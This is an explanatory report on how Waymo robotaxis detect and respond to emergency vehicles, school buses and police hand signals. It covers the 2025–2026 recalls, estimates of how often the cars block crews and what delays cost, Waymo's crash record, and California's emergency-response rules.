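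The school-bus recall of December 2025 raises a similar doubt about whether software updates work. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the company's update had failed to stop them passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, according to Claims Journal. NHTSA can keep investigating a defect after a recall, but it may learn that a remedy is inadequate only after the cars have returned to the same situations. The DMV's ban instead requires Waymo to show that the problem is fixed before its driverless cars return to California's freeways.

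Software fixes are much faster than conventional recalls, which also miss many vehicles. Waymo's safety committee met the day after the May entries and restricted freeway driving, and the company had reprogrammed thousands of cars by the end of June. That speed helps when the company knows what is wrong, but it also makes it easier to return cars to the road before anyone knows whether the repair works.

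Restricting where the cars drive is a more dependable remedy because it doesn't require them to recognize anything. Waymo had already done this for flooded roads. NHTSA wrote in its letter on the flooding recall that the company had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a permanent remedy. Restrictions reduce service, but Waymo can accept that on freeways because its cars can use other streets.

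Waymo cannot protect emergency crews in the same way, because a fire or shooting can happen on any street it serves. It could stop serving a neighbourhood after an emergency began, but the first robotaxis to arrive would still have to recognize the tape, smoke or parked fire engines themselves.

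## Sirens, flashing lights and officers' hand signals

An approaching ambulance, unlike stationary cones and parked fire engines, gives a robotaxi only seconds to respond. The software has to detect the ambulance, work out whether the robotaxi is in its way, and then pull over, wait or drive on. An officer directing traffic poses a similar problem because one gesture can change the right response. Waymo has recalled its software twice because cars that had correctly stopped, once for school buses and once for officers' hand signals, set off again too soon.

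### Hearing and seeing an emergency vehicle

Microphones often detect an emergency vehicle first, because sound carries around corners. Software searches the street noise for a siren's rising and falling pitch, which changes slowly in the "wail" and several times a second in the "yelp".

The car can work out the siren's direction because the sound reaches each microphone at a slightly different time. Suppose two microphones are five feet apart across the roof. Sound travels about 1,125 feet a second, so it reaches both at once if the siren is straight ahead, and 4.4 milliseconds apart if the siren is directly to one side. For directions in between, the siren's angle from straight ahead, θ, follows from sin θ = 1,125 × *t* ÷ 5, where *t* is the delay in seconds. A delay of 2.2 milliseconds puts the siren about 30 degrees to one side. A siren in front and one behind can produce the same delay,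 so the car needs more than two microphones to tell them apart. Echoes are harder to deal with, because on a street of tall buildings the loudest sound may come off a wall on the wrong side.

Cameras show a vehicle's type and whether its emergency lights are on. A single image may catch the lights between flashes. A light that flashes 75 times a minute takes 0.8 seconds to complete a cycle, so the software has to compare images over about a second. The software also needs the light's colour and position to tell it from a turn signal, which flashes at a similar rate.

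Lidar measures an emergency vehicle's size and position and, over successive scans, its speed. It uses its own infrared laser, so flashing lights don't disturb it much, but it can't detect whether they are on. A fire engine going to a fire and one returning to its station produce almost the same lidar image.

The software combines these clues. A siren with no emergency vehicle in view is a reason to slow down and stay out of the next intersection. If the siren and flashing lights are getting closer, the car must yield. Flashing lights on a stationary vehicle usually mark an emergency scene. A fire engine approaching at 35 miles an hour covers about 51 feet a second, so a stationary robotaxi that detects it 500 feet away has about ten seconds to get out of its way.

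Hawkins (2024), in *Waymo’s robotaxis pass the first responder test*, reported that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had evaluated Waymo's cars and found that they could detect emergency vehicles and respond to traffic officers' hand signals. This is good evidence that the cars have these abilities, but much weaker evidence about how often they fail on real streets. Less than two years later, Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet over a problem with hand signals.

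### Whether flashing lights interfere with detection

Emergency lights can make a vehicle harder for a camera system to detect. Bright light scatters inside the lens and washes out part of the image, most severely against a dark background.

The concern arose mainly from driver-assistance systems, which need a person to keep watching the road. By June 2022, NHTSA was investigating 16 crashes in which Teslas using one such system, Autopilot, had hit parked emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. Possible causes included flashing lights, inattentive drivers and the way some driver-assistance software discounts stationary objects so that cars don't brake for signs and bridges.

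In *PaniCar* (2025), researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel and the Japanese company Fujitsu studied how emergency lights affect driver-assistance systems. They tested seven commercial products, four object detectors (software that finds cars and people in images) and 14 flashing patterns. A detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a driving system ignores objects that score below a set threshold. When the emergency lights were on, the vehicle's score fluctuated and could fall below the threshold, so the system would briefly treat the road as empty. The researchers also developed a software fix, which raised the average score by 0.20 and narrowed the fluctuations by 0.33 in tests on two detectors.

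None of the products was a driverless system. A robotaxi's lidar and radar would normally keep tracking a fire engine that its cameras had briefly lost, so these results are weak evidence about whether a Waymo would hit one. They are more relevant to judgements that depend heavily on cameras, such as whether the fire engine's lights are on and what the people beside it are doing.

Reflective clothing may cause a similar problem. In 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, reported tests in which three ordinary cars with automatic braking approached a pedestrian dummy in the dark. Two often failed to brake when the dummy wore reflective strips like those on a traffic officer's vest. These were driver-assistance systems too, and a robotaxi's lidar should detect the person. But lidar can't fully replace the cameras that the car needs to read an officer's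 gestures.

### Pulling over, waiting or moving on

After the software detects an emergency vehicle, it predicts the vehicle's path and checks whether the robotaxi is in it. The right response depends on how much space is available and whether something else requires the car to stay still.

| Situation | Right response | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Siren audible, no vehicle in view | Slow down and keep out of the intersection | Stopping in the middle of it |
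| Ambulance behind, space at the kerb | Pull over and stop until it has passed | Stopping in the lane |
| Ambulance behind, no space at the kerb | Drive on to the nearest gap | Stopping to wait for remote help |
| Parked fire engine with lights on, lane beside it open | Change lanes or slow down, then pass | Waiting for the lights to go off |
| School bus with red lights flashing | Stay stopped until the lights go off | Moving to get out of the bus's way |
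| Officer holding traffic | Stay stopped until the officer waves | Moving when the officer is out of sight |

Flashing red lights therefore require a driver to clear the way for a fire engine coming up behind, but to stay still for a stopped school bus. Human drivers learn these as separate rules and seldom confuse them. A robotaxi's software also has to weigh its predictions of what the other vehicle will do, and Waymo's December 2025 recall shows how a mistake in this step can make the car follow the wrong rule.

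### The school-bus recall

In its report on recall 25E084, published by NHTSA, Waymo described the error as a conflict between two reasonable aims. The company had designed its automated driving system (ADS) to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", and gave public buses and school buses as examples. The error developed in this order:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
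2. The software determined that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. It selected driving on as the way to stop impeding it.
4. The car set off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its arm was still out.

The recall shows that a feature meant to keep cars out of other vehicles' way can make them move when they are required to stay stopped. Waymo's description of the priority vehicles could include ambulances but doesn't mention them, so the recall doesn't show that a feature for ambulances caused cars to pass school buses.

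The features were not new and had not caused the problem on their own. It appeared with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do, and with the new predictions the software began to treat the cars as obstructing school buses.

Suppose, for example, that a car moves off whenever its software estimates more than a 50 percent chance that the car is blocking a bus. For a bus that is letting children off, the old prediction method gives 30 percent and the new one gives 60 percent. The car now drives past, although nobody has changed the rule about making way. Engineers who tested only that rule would find nothing wrong with it.

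Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. In October its engineers traced the cause while analysing a rise in cars passing buses. On October 30 the company's Field Safety Committee approved a repair outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it between November 5 and 17, finishing 56 days after the first known case. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on December 10.

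Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect, the last dated November 14, and knew of no collisions. It acknowledged that passing a stopped school bus could raise the risk of a crash, but said that the sensors and software for avoiding people had kept working. Those systems reduce the danger but don't remove it, because a child can run out from behind a bus too late for any vehicle to stop. This is why the law requires drivers to wait even when the road looks clear.

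The repair changed the software's priorities so that getting out of another vehicle's way no longer took precedence over staying stopped for a school bus. This is a sounder remedy than adjusting the predictions alone, because the car should still wait if the new software wrongly predicts that the bus is about to leave, provided the car has detected the lights or the arm.

### NHTSA's query into the repair

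NHTSA had been investigating Waymo since October 2025, after one of its driverless cars went around a stopped school bus, passing students on one side and the extended stop arm on the other. In its opening notice, NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had occurred, because the cars were covering about two million miles a week.

The agency sent Waymo detailed questions on December 3 and, according to Brady (2025), gave it until January 20, 2026, to answer. NHTSA asked about any Waymo that passed a bus that was loading or unloading passengers, preparing to do so or finishing, or that had its stop arm out. These questions cover much more than the defect in the recall. They would include a car that failed to detect the bus, which Waymo's repair would not fix. The repair also would not help a car that had received bad advice from a remote worker, as in the case that federal accident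 investigators described.

Local counts also suggest there may have been other causes. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total is about twice the 12 citations that Waymo attributed to the defect, but the gap proves little by itself because a violation caught on camera may not lead to a citation.

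In one Austin case, a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing the street. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Waymo had written to reassure the school district, but the district complained that the company's updates were "clearly not working as intended". Some of the cars involved may not have had the final repair, which Waymo was still installing in mid-November.

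That excuse does not apply to the incidents that happened after the repair and led NHTSA to open a recall query on November 9, 2026. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency intends to find out what caused those incidents.

Most incidents came after the repair, but that period also had nearly four times as many school days. The faulty software was in wide use for roughly 45 school days, and there were about 170 between the repair and the query. With a similar number of cars, most incidents would fall in the later period unless the repair had cut the daily rate by about three quarters. The update may therefore have helped a good deal, but it clearly left some cause of illegal passing in place, or a later release introduced one, as the August 2025 release had done.

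### Reading an officer's hand

To obey a traffic officer, a robotaxi must first recognize the gesture. Its software typically finds the person in the camera images, estimates the positions of the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and tracks them for a second or so. It must then judge whether the person has authority over traffic and which vehicles the gesture is for. An officer may hold one lane with a flat palm while waving another through with the other hand.

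It is hard to tell from a distance whether someone directing traffic has the authority to do so. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. A car that obeyed anyone would be easy to send into danger, but one that obeyed only people in full uniform would ignore a firefighter in shirtsleeves or a roadworker who had stepped in after a crash. Stopping for a stranger usually does little harm, so the car could reasonably require better evidence before going through a red light than before stopping at a green one. Hogan also notes that an officer might direct a robotaxi onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use, and it would then have to either disobey the officer or break its own restrictions.

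Different officers also use different gestures, and at night they may use a flashlight instead of an open hand. PERF, an American police research organization, reports that an earlier discussion of driverless cars identified standard protocols for police encounters as one need. Such protocols could include a shared set of hand signals, but officers would have to remember them in an emergency, and the signals would not help if the car could no longer detect the officer.

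### The hand-signal recall

A Waymo was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, leading to a collision, according to Claims Journal. Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA on November 19, 2026, the same day as its recall over closed freeway lanes.

A Waymo car that had stopped for an officer's hand signal might not stay stopped and could enter the intersection without permission, according to NHTSA's summary of the defect, as reported by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面新闻) in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems whose software predates an update of September 17, 2026.

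Waymo said it completed the update on November 6. The two dates would fit if the repair first appeared in the September release and took until November to reach every car. In that case, some Waymos would have driven for up to 50 days without a repair that others already had. The August 2025 release also took several weeks to reach the whole fleet, whereas the urgent school-bus update took 12 days. Either way, every car had the new software about two weeks before Waymo announced the recall, so the announcement came too late to warn police about cars that still had the defect.

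The defect is easiest to understand as a problem of memory. The planning software recalculates the car's path many times a second from what the sensors detect, but an officer's order to stop remains in force when a truck passes between the officer and the car. The software therefore has to keep a record of the order and decide when it expires. If the record lasted two seconds after the last sight of the officer, a truck that hid the officer for three seconds would be enough to release the car. If it lasted until the officer waved, the car could still be waiting after the officer had left. (Neither is a description of Waymo's design.)

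A better rule would have the car follow the officer's order until it detected a release signal or had good evidence that the officer had left, such as a clear view of the place where the officer had stood and other traffic moving normally. If it had neither, the car could ask for remote assistance. That works for one car at one intersection, but after a big event or in a blackout, when officers direct traffic in many places, the requests would add to the same queue that overwhelmed Waymo's staff in San Francisco.

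The recall also doesn't address cars that stay stopped when responders want them to move. At Sixth and Guadalupe in Austin, several Waymos stayed put while firefighters and police tried to wave them on. Software that holds a stopped car in place more firmly won't make the car respond sooner to an officer's signal to go, and could make it respond later if the software can't reliably identify the gesture.

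### The conflict between clearing the way and staying put

Simple arithmetic shows why avoiding one of these mistakes makes the other more likely. Let *p* be the software's estimate of the chance that the car should move to let someone through, *B* the harm if the car stays when it should have moved, and *M* the harm if it moves when it should have stayed. Moving is the better choice when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *M*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *M* ÷ (*M* + *B*). The figures below are invented, but their order is realistic.

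| Situation | Harm of moving wrongly (*M*) | Harm of staying wrongly (*B*) | Move if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| City bus behind, clear road ahead | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Ambulance behind, clear road ahead | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Ambulance behind, officer holding traffic ahead | 27 | 9 | 75% |
| School bus with lights flashing | 99 | 1 | 99% |

Suppose a company responded to complaints about blocked ambulances by making its cars move, in every situation, once the software estimated a 10 percent chance that they were blocking another vehicle. The cars would clear the way for ambulances promptly, but they would also drive past school buses when they should wait. If the threshold were 99 percent in every situation, the cars would wait properly for school buses but would stay in front of ambulances until the software was almost certain they were in the way.

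The threshold therefore has to depend on the situation, which the software must recognize correctly before it can choose a threshold. A car that missed the flashing lights on a school bus and treated it as a city bus would apply the 50 percent threshold and could drive past the children. Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones involved a similar imbalance, which the company blamed partly on its cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

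Better detection helps in both directions because it moves *p* closer to 0 or 100 percent, leaving fewer doubtful cases. A more modest option is to give the car an alternative to staying or going. If an ambulance comes up behind a robotaxi at an intersection where an officer is holding traffic, the car can often pull to the kerb without crossing the stop line, as human drivers routinely do. On a narrow street, though, it may have no room to move until the officer lets it through.

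Testing also has to cover both kinds of mistake. Any change that makes cars quicker to clear the way should be tested before release on recorded encounters with school buses and traffic officers, and any change that makes them wait longer should be tested on recorded encounters with ambulances. The August 2025 release shows that changes to prediction need these tests too, even when engineers haven't changed the rules for yielding.

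The recall system gives companies a stronger reason to fix cars that drive on when they shouldn't than cars that wait too long. Waymo's recalls over school buses, flooded roads, construction zones, closed lanes and hand signals all concerned cars that drove on when they should have stopped, stayed stopped or kept out. Those mistakes can lead to a citation or a collision, and so to a defect report. A car that waits too long in front of an ambulance usually causes only a delay, which may go unrecorded. If companies adjust their software mainly in response to recalls, their cars are likely to become more hesitant and block emergency crews more often.

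## How often it happens and what a delay costs

No American agency counts how often robotaxis delay emergency crews. City officials, reporters and companies have published numbers, but they counted different things over different periods. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a rate from any of these numbers.

### The counts that exist

The San Francisco Fire Department's records are the most relevant, since officers write them and they concern emergency work. Mariano Elias of the department told reporters in July 2026 that it had 31 internal reports, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). That can't be all of them, because the department's forms from April 2022 to August 2023 alone describe 68 incidents. The 31 may be only recent reports, or only those about Waymo. Elias described engines coming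 "nose to nose with a Waymo" that detects the siren and stops where it is, a problem crews were already reporting in 2023.

Austin's public dashboard lists a much higher total. It showed 230 incidents in early March 2026, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and 248 by the time of the April hearing, according to The Austin Chronicle. Both totals count incidents since 2023, including collisions, near misses and blocked traffic as well as cars that ignored police. City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* explains that transport staff compile the list from other departments and from residents' requests to the city's 311 line. The city does not validate the reports.

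The underlying records are a mixture, with each complaint or police report counted as one entry. Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024) found complaints about cars idling all night on residential streets, along with three police reports about Waymos from October 19, 2024, when the city had a Formula 1 weekend and a major football game. In one report, an officer wrote that a Waymo had failed to yield to two uniformed police with lights and sirens on.

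Press tallies depend on what reporters can find. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that CNN collected hundreds of incidents, but they include flooded streets and close calls with cyclists. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. TechCrunch, a technology news site, counted only cases in which responders had to take control of a Waymo, and found six by March 2026. Its reporters relied on public records, body-camera footage and interviews, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. This count leaves out cases in which the crew found another route or Waymo's staff moved the car.

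Live in the Future added later cases to TechCrunch's six, for a total of ten, and calculated one incident per 9 to 10 million miles. The list is not very reliable. It apparently counts the Dallas gas explosion twice, once among the cases up to March, although it happened in May, and again as a Dallas blockage in May. Two other entries are the July 4 stalls and a Waymo that caught fire the same day, and the article doesn't connect either to a blocked crew. Without these, about seven cases remain.

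The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI systems, is also a poor source for counting events, because its editors group similar events under the first one reported.

### Why federal records miss a blocked ambulance

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance for ten minutes without a collision, the company has no crash to report. In July 2026, NHTSA announced that it had identified a "clear pattern" of interference with responders and documented "multiple instances", but neither phrase gives a rate.

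A company may have to report a crash that its car helped cause without touching anything. Waymo rightly leaves such crashes out of its published comparison with human drivers, because police data also omit vehicles that made no contact. As a result, if an ambulance swerved around a stopped Waymo and struck a third car, the comparison would not count the crash against Waymo.

The order doesn't require companies to report their mileage either. Only Waymo volunteers it, so outsiders can't calculate even a crash rate for Zoox or Tesla. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts congresswoman, told a House hearing in January 2026 that Congress needed more data, "especially on unexpected stoppages and how they affect first responders", according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Some bills now in Congress would require companies to report such data.

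### A rough rate

Waymo says its cars drove 82.4 million driverless miles in the Bay Area through June 2026. If San Francisco's 31 reports all concern Waymo and cover all of that driving, there was one report per 2.7 million miles. The company was driving about four million miles a week nationwide, so at the same rate its cars would have blocked a crew about 1.5 times a week.

The true rate in San Francisco is probably higher, because many of the Bay Area miles were driven outside the city, where its fire department doesn't work. If the reports cover only the past year or two, the cars also drove far fewer miles in that time. But San Francisco's narrow, crowded streets probably make blockages more common there than in Phoenix, so a national estimate based on the city's rate may be too high.

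Under-reporting could change the answer much more, because an officer has to decide after a call that a minute's delay deserves a form. Austin's records give a hint of how much cities miss. The city recorded two collisions involving a self-driving car in 2024, roughly a tenth of the nearly two dozen the Tribune counted in federal data. Cities may catch a larger share of blockages, since companies had to report even trivial scrapes to NHTSA at the time, and a fire crew is bound to notice a car in its way.

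| Share of blockages that crews report | Miles per blockage | Blockages a week nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7 million | 1.5 |
| Half | 1.3 million | 3 |
| One in ten | 270,000 | 15 |
| One in fifty | 53,000 | 75 |

The bottom row is close to Understanding AI's estimate of just under one incident per 60,000 miles in 2023, when senior officers were pressing crews to file reports. If crews still report incidents as diligently, the cars have improved about fortyfold, but if most crews have stopped filing reports, the cars may hardly have improved at all.

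A Waymo spokesperson said in July 2026 that the company's cars met active emergency vehicles 50,000 times a week in California and interacted "appropriately" in the overwhelming majority of cases. The source is Live in the Future's *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week*, another AI-written article. California accounts for a little over half of Waymo's miles, so the figure implies an encounter about every 44 miles there, which is plausible in a dense city if passing a parked patrol car counts. "Overwhelming majority" could describe very different failure rates. If 99 percent of the encounters went well, 500 a week would go badly, and at 99.99 percent only five would.

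Nobody appears to have published a comparable rate for human drivers. The available figures on crashes involving emergency vehicles don't fill this gap, because a driver who stops in front of an ambulance without hitting it leaves no record. The records are also one-sided. For example, the officer wrote the first San Francisco report about the Cruise car, not the garbage truck blocking the other half of the street.

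A fire department could estimate how often human drivers obstruct its crews with fairly little work, by reviewing a few months of footage from its engines' dashboard cameras and logging every vehicle that delayed the crew by more than, say, ten seconds. The length of each delay would matter as much as the number of delays. Human drivers may well get in the way more often per mile than Waymo's cars do, but a firefighter can usually get them to move by shouting.

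### What a minute is worth

Cardiac arrest is the clearest case in which minutes matter. Larsen, Eisenberg and colleagues (1993), in *Predicting Survival from Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, studied 1,667 patients in King County, Washington, whose hearts were in a rhythm that a shock can correct. They fitted this model:

Survival = 67% − 2.3 × (minutes to CPR) − 1.1 × (minutes to the first shock) − 2.1 × (minutes to advanced care)

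If a bystander starts CPR after two minutes, and the crew gives a shock after eight and advanced care after ten, the model estimates survival at about 33 percent. If a blocked street delays the crew by three minutes, survival falls to 23 percent. If nobody starts CPR until the crew arrives, the same delay cuts survival from about 19 percent to 2 percent. The team had chosen patients with a good chance of survival, and the model's constant rate of decline is only an approximation, but later guidance gives losses of a similar size. Live in the Future cites a range of 5 to 10 percent a minute from the American Heart Association and a German registry.

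Cardiac arrests make up well under 1% of ambulance calls. American crews answered about 60 million calls in 2024, according to the same site's article on Waymo's encounters, and roughly 350,000 cardiac arrests happen outside hospitals each year.

The evidence that minutes matter for seriously injured patients is weak. Newgard and colleagues (2010) followed 3,656 such patients, taken by 146 ambulance agencies to 51 North American trauma hospitals, and found no link between the time ambulance crews took and deaths in hospital. But crews hurry most with the patients who look worst, which could hide a benefit from speed.

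Marathons offer a better test because road closures delay patients regardless of how ill they are. *Delays in Emergency Care and Mortality during Major U.S. Marathons* (Jena et al., 2017) compared older patients admitted with heart attacks or cardiac arrest on race days in 11 cities with similar patients admitted on other days. Ambulance journeys to hospital took 4.4 minutes longer on race mornings. Within 30 days, 28.2 percent of the race-day patients died, compared with 24.9 percent of the others. Ambulance delays may not explain the whole difference, since patients who travelled by car also had to get past the closed roads. Still, this is probably the closest existing evidence for how a street full of stalled robotaxis would affect patients.

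The average effect across all kinds of emergencies is much smaller. In a 2026 study in *Epidemiology*, Norwegian researchers found that a five-minute ambulance delay raised the probability of death by 0.10 percentage points, according to Live in the Future. That is one extra death for every 1,000 patients delayed.

There is no such simple figure for fires, but they now grow fast. Kerber (2012), working for the testing company Underwriters Laboratories, burned furnished living rooms side by side. Rooms with modern synthetic furniture reached flashover, when everything in the room ignites at once, in under five minutes, while the fastest room with older furnishings took more than 29. The American standard for city fire departments allows the first engine four minutes to drive to the scene, so even a short blockage can make the crew arrive after flashover.

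### Whether anyone has died

No public evidence firmly links a death or a worse medical outcome to a robotaxi's obstruction. Paramedics blamed two Cruise cars in the 2023 death on Harrison Street, but the delay was probably too short to have mattered. Ambulance officials in Austin ruled out an effect on patients at the mass shooting, at least from the blockage on Nueces Street. In the longest known delay, an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late during San Francisco's blackout, and the city has not said what happened to the patient. The Cruise passenger's injury in August 2023 came from a collision with a fire engine, not a delay.

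This lack of proof is less reassuring than it seems. If robotaxis delayed 15 crews a week by five minutes each, the Norwegian figure would imply less than one extra death a year. Nobody could identify that death, because a patient who dies of a heart attack after a delay looks much like one who would have died anyway.

### The crash record

The case for robotaxis rests on the crashes they avoid. Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026.

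| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of fault. Its benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because drivers fail to report an estimated 32 percent of them, but doesn't correct the other two rows. The method can't adjust for time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk and drowsy drivers. That is fair for measuring a change from today's roads,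 but a sober taxi driver would be a tougher comparison.

The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that compared federal reports on driverless cars with police-reported crashes of human drivers. To make the two comparable, the researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes, then read the remaining 736 reports and judged that a typical driver would have reported only 22 percent to the police (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

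In the study, Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study ended in 2024, so it covers less than a fifth of the miles Waymo has now driven.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two other limits. The cars did not use freeways during the study, and freeways account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Robotaxis also often drive empty, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. The second limit affects the airbag figures less, because the other car's airbag goes off whether or not anyone is riding in the Waymo. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so one would expect only about three deaths in 271 million miles, which is too few to show how much safer Waymo's cars are by that measure.

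### Setting one against the other

Waymo estimated earlier in 2026 that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) reports that Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, spent weeks studying an earlier release of the data and found a similar reduction. Blocked ambulances seem to get too much attention to people who accept these numbers. Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the toll of human driving. Smart Cities Dive likewise suggested that news of flooded streets and blocked emergency vehicles might be overshadowing the cars' overall safety record.

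A rough calculation supports this view, though with a large margin of error. One crash avoided every eight days is about 45 a year. If one in ten of those would have killed somebody, which is a guess, the cars save four or five lives a year. At one death per 1,000 five-minute delays, robotaxis would have to delay about 4,500 patients a year, or nearly 90 a week, to cancel that out. This is slightly more than the worst row of the table of blockages. Deaths from delay would equal about a sixth of the lives saved if crews report one blockage in ten, and less than a fiftieth if they report every one. The real balance is probably better for the robotaxis, because most known blockages lasted less than five minutes and the calculation ignores the serious injuries the cars prevent.

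The calculation leaves out fires and treats blockages as separate events of average seriousness. In the San Francisco blackout, the cars stopped on the same evening that emergency calls rose sharply. An ambulance that can normally go around the block may find another stalled robotaxi there. A similar mass stoppage during an earthquake could cause more deaths than years of isolated blockages, and the average rate would not reflect that risk.

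Avoiding crashes mostly benefits people on the road, while the person waiting for a delayed ambulance may be at home and may never have ridden in a robotaxi. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, told CNN that the shift to driverless cars replaces one set of transport problems with another, according to Maxwell.

Comparing the crashes robotaxis prevent with the blockages they cause matters most for a proposal to take the cars off the road, which would prevent the blockages but give up the reduction in crashes. It matters little to whether companies should have to fix the blockages, because a Waymo that pulled over properly for ambulances would still avoid the same crashes, unless the requirement were so expensive or slow to meet that it kept many robotaxis off the road. Neither the companies nor their critics have published an estimate of what a fix would cost.

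## State rules in California and Texas

California and Texas both allow robotaxis but make the companies responsible for moving them out of the way in an emergency. California sets deadlines in seconds and minutes, which local officials can trigger. Texas requires a company to obtain a state authorization and file an emergency plan, and it can withdraw the authorization if the cars prove dangerous.

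### AB 1777 and the DMV's rules

Phil Ting, a state assembly member from San Francisco, wrote Assembly Bill 1777 after the city's public safety officials complained about driverless cars. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024. According to the Office of Assemblymember Ting (2024), Ting had ridden in a driverless car and found it safe, but wanted rules in place before the cars became common.

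The DMV spent twenty months turning the law into regulations, which it adopted on April 28, 2026. Some took effect immediately, and the emergency provisions followed on July 1 (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*, 2026). A second law, Senate Bill 1246, adds duties from 2028.

| What the company must do | In force from |
|---|---|
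| Give emergency crews a response plan | 2018, with more detail under the 2026 rules |
| Answer responders within 30 seconds, by phone and through the car | July 1, 2026 |
| Give police and firefighters access to any manual override, and train them to use it | July 1, 2026 |
| Direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of a geofence notice | July 1, 2026 |
| Forward police notices of traffic violations to the DMV | July 1, 2026 |
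| Acknowledge a geofence notice within two minutes | July 1, 2028 |
| Send a technician when responders ask for one | July 1, 2028 |

The Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a June hearing, gives January 1, 2026, as the start date for the police notices. But the California DMV's own memo to the companies, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), gives July 1.

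Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code (reproduced on FindLaw) sets out most of a robotaxi company's duties toward emergency responders. The company must run a free phone line whenever one of its driverless cars is on a public road, and a person with an overview of the whole fleet must answer within 30 seconds. An official beside a car must also be able to reach someone through its speakers within 30 seconds. Whoever answers must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

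California's 30-second limit applies only to answering the call, and the law sets no deadline for moving the car. The 53-minute call during the San Francisco blackout would almost certainly have broken the rule. But after the Dallas gas explosion, Waymo's assistant seems to have answered the deputy constable quickly, so the same call might have complied in California even though the exchange took about three and a half minutes.

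The override duty applies only to cars that have an override system, and it mentions police and firefighters but not paramedics. Companies must train police and firefighters to use the system and review that training regularly. The DMV may renew or expand a company's permit only if the company certifies that it meets these requirements, so this check relies on the company's own statement.

California has required response plans since 2018, and they now have to contain much more. A company must include pictures of its vehicles and explain how to approach one safely, how to tell whether it is driving itself, and how to disconnect the power and get it off the road. It must update the plan every year. A crew that has read the plan would know most of what the officer on Nueces Street in Austin knew, though firefighters still have to remember the plan for every company on their streets.

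### What has to happen within two minutes

California's statute calls a geofence notice an "emergency geofencing message". A dispatcher, police officer or other first responder can send one by any common method, identify the place by address, intersection or coordinates, and state how long the restriction will last. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, but the statute sets no deadline for cars already there to leave.

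The California DMV (2025) first proposed a stricter rule, defining an "avoidance area" as a place where driverless cars could not operate until the agency that closed it allowed them back. Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute, and the DMV agreed in its statement of reasons to align the definition with the law. The adopted text refers to an area that the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid for the stated time.

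The change also means that, under the final rule, a closure ends when its stated time runs out unless an official extends it, and an incident commander dealing with a growing fire may forget to do that. Under the draft, an area would have stayed closed until somebody reopened it, which could have left streets off limits for hours after the crews had gone.

The California DMV's announcement makes the rules sound firmer than their text. The DMV wrote that cars already inside a zone must exit, that no others may enter, and that violations could lead to permit restrictions or suspension. Under the text, however, a company that sends its direction within two minutes has met that deadline even if one of its cars then enters the zone. The DMV could still act against the company, probably under its broader power to restrict operations that endanger the public.

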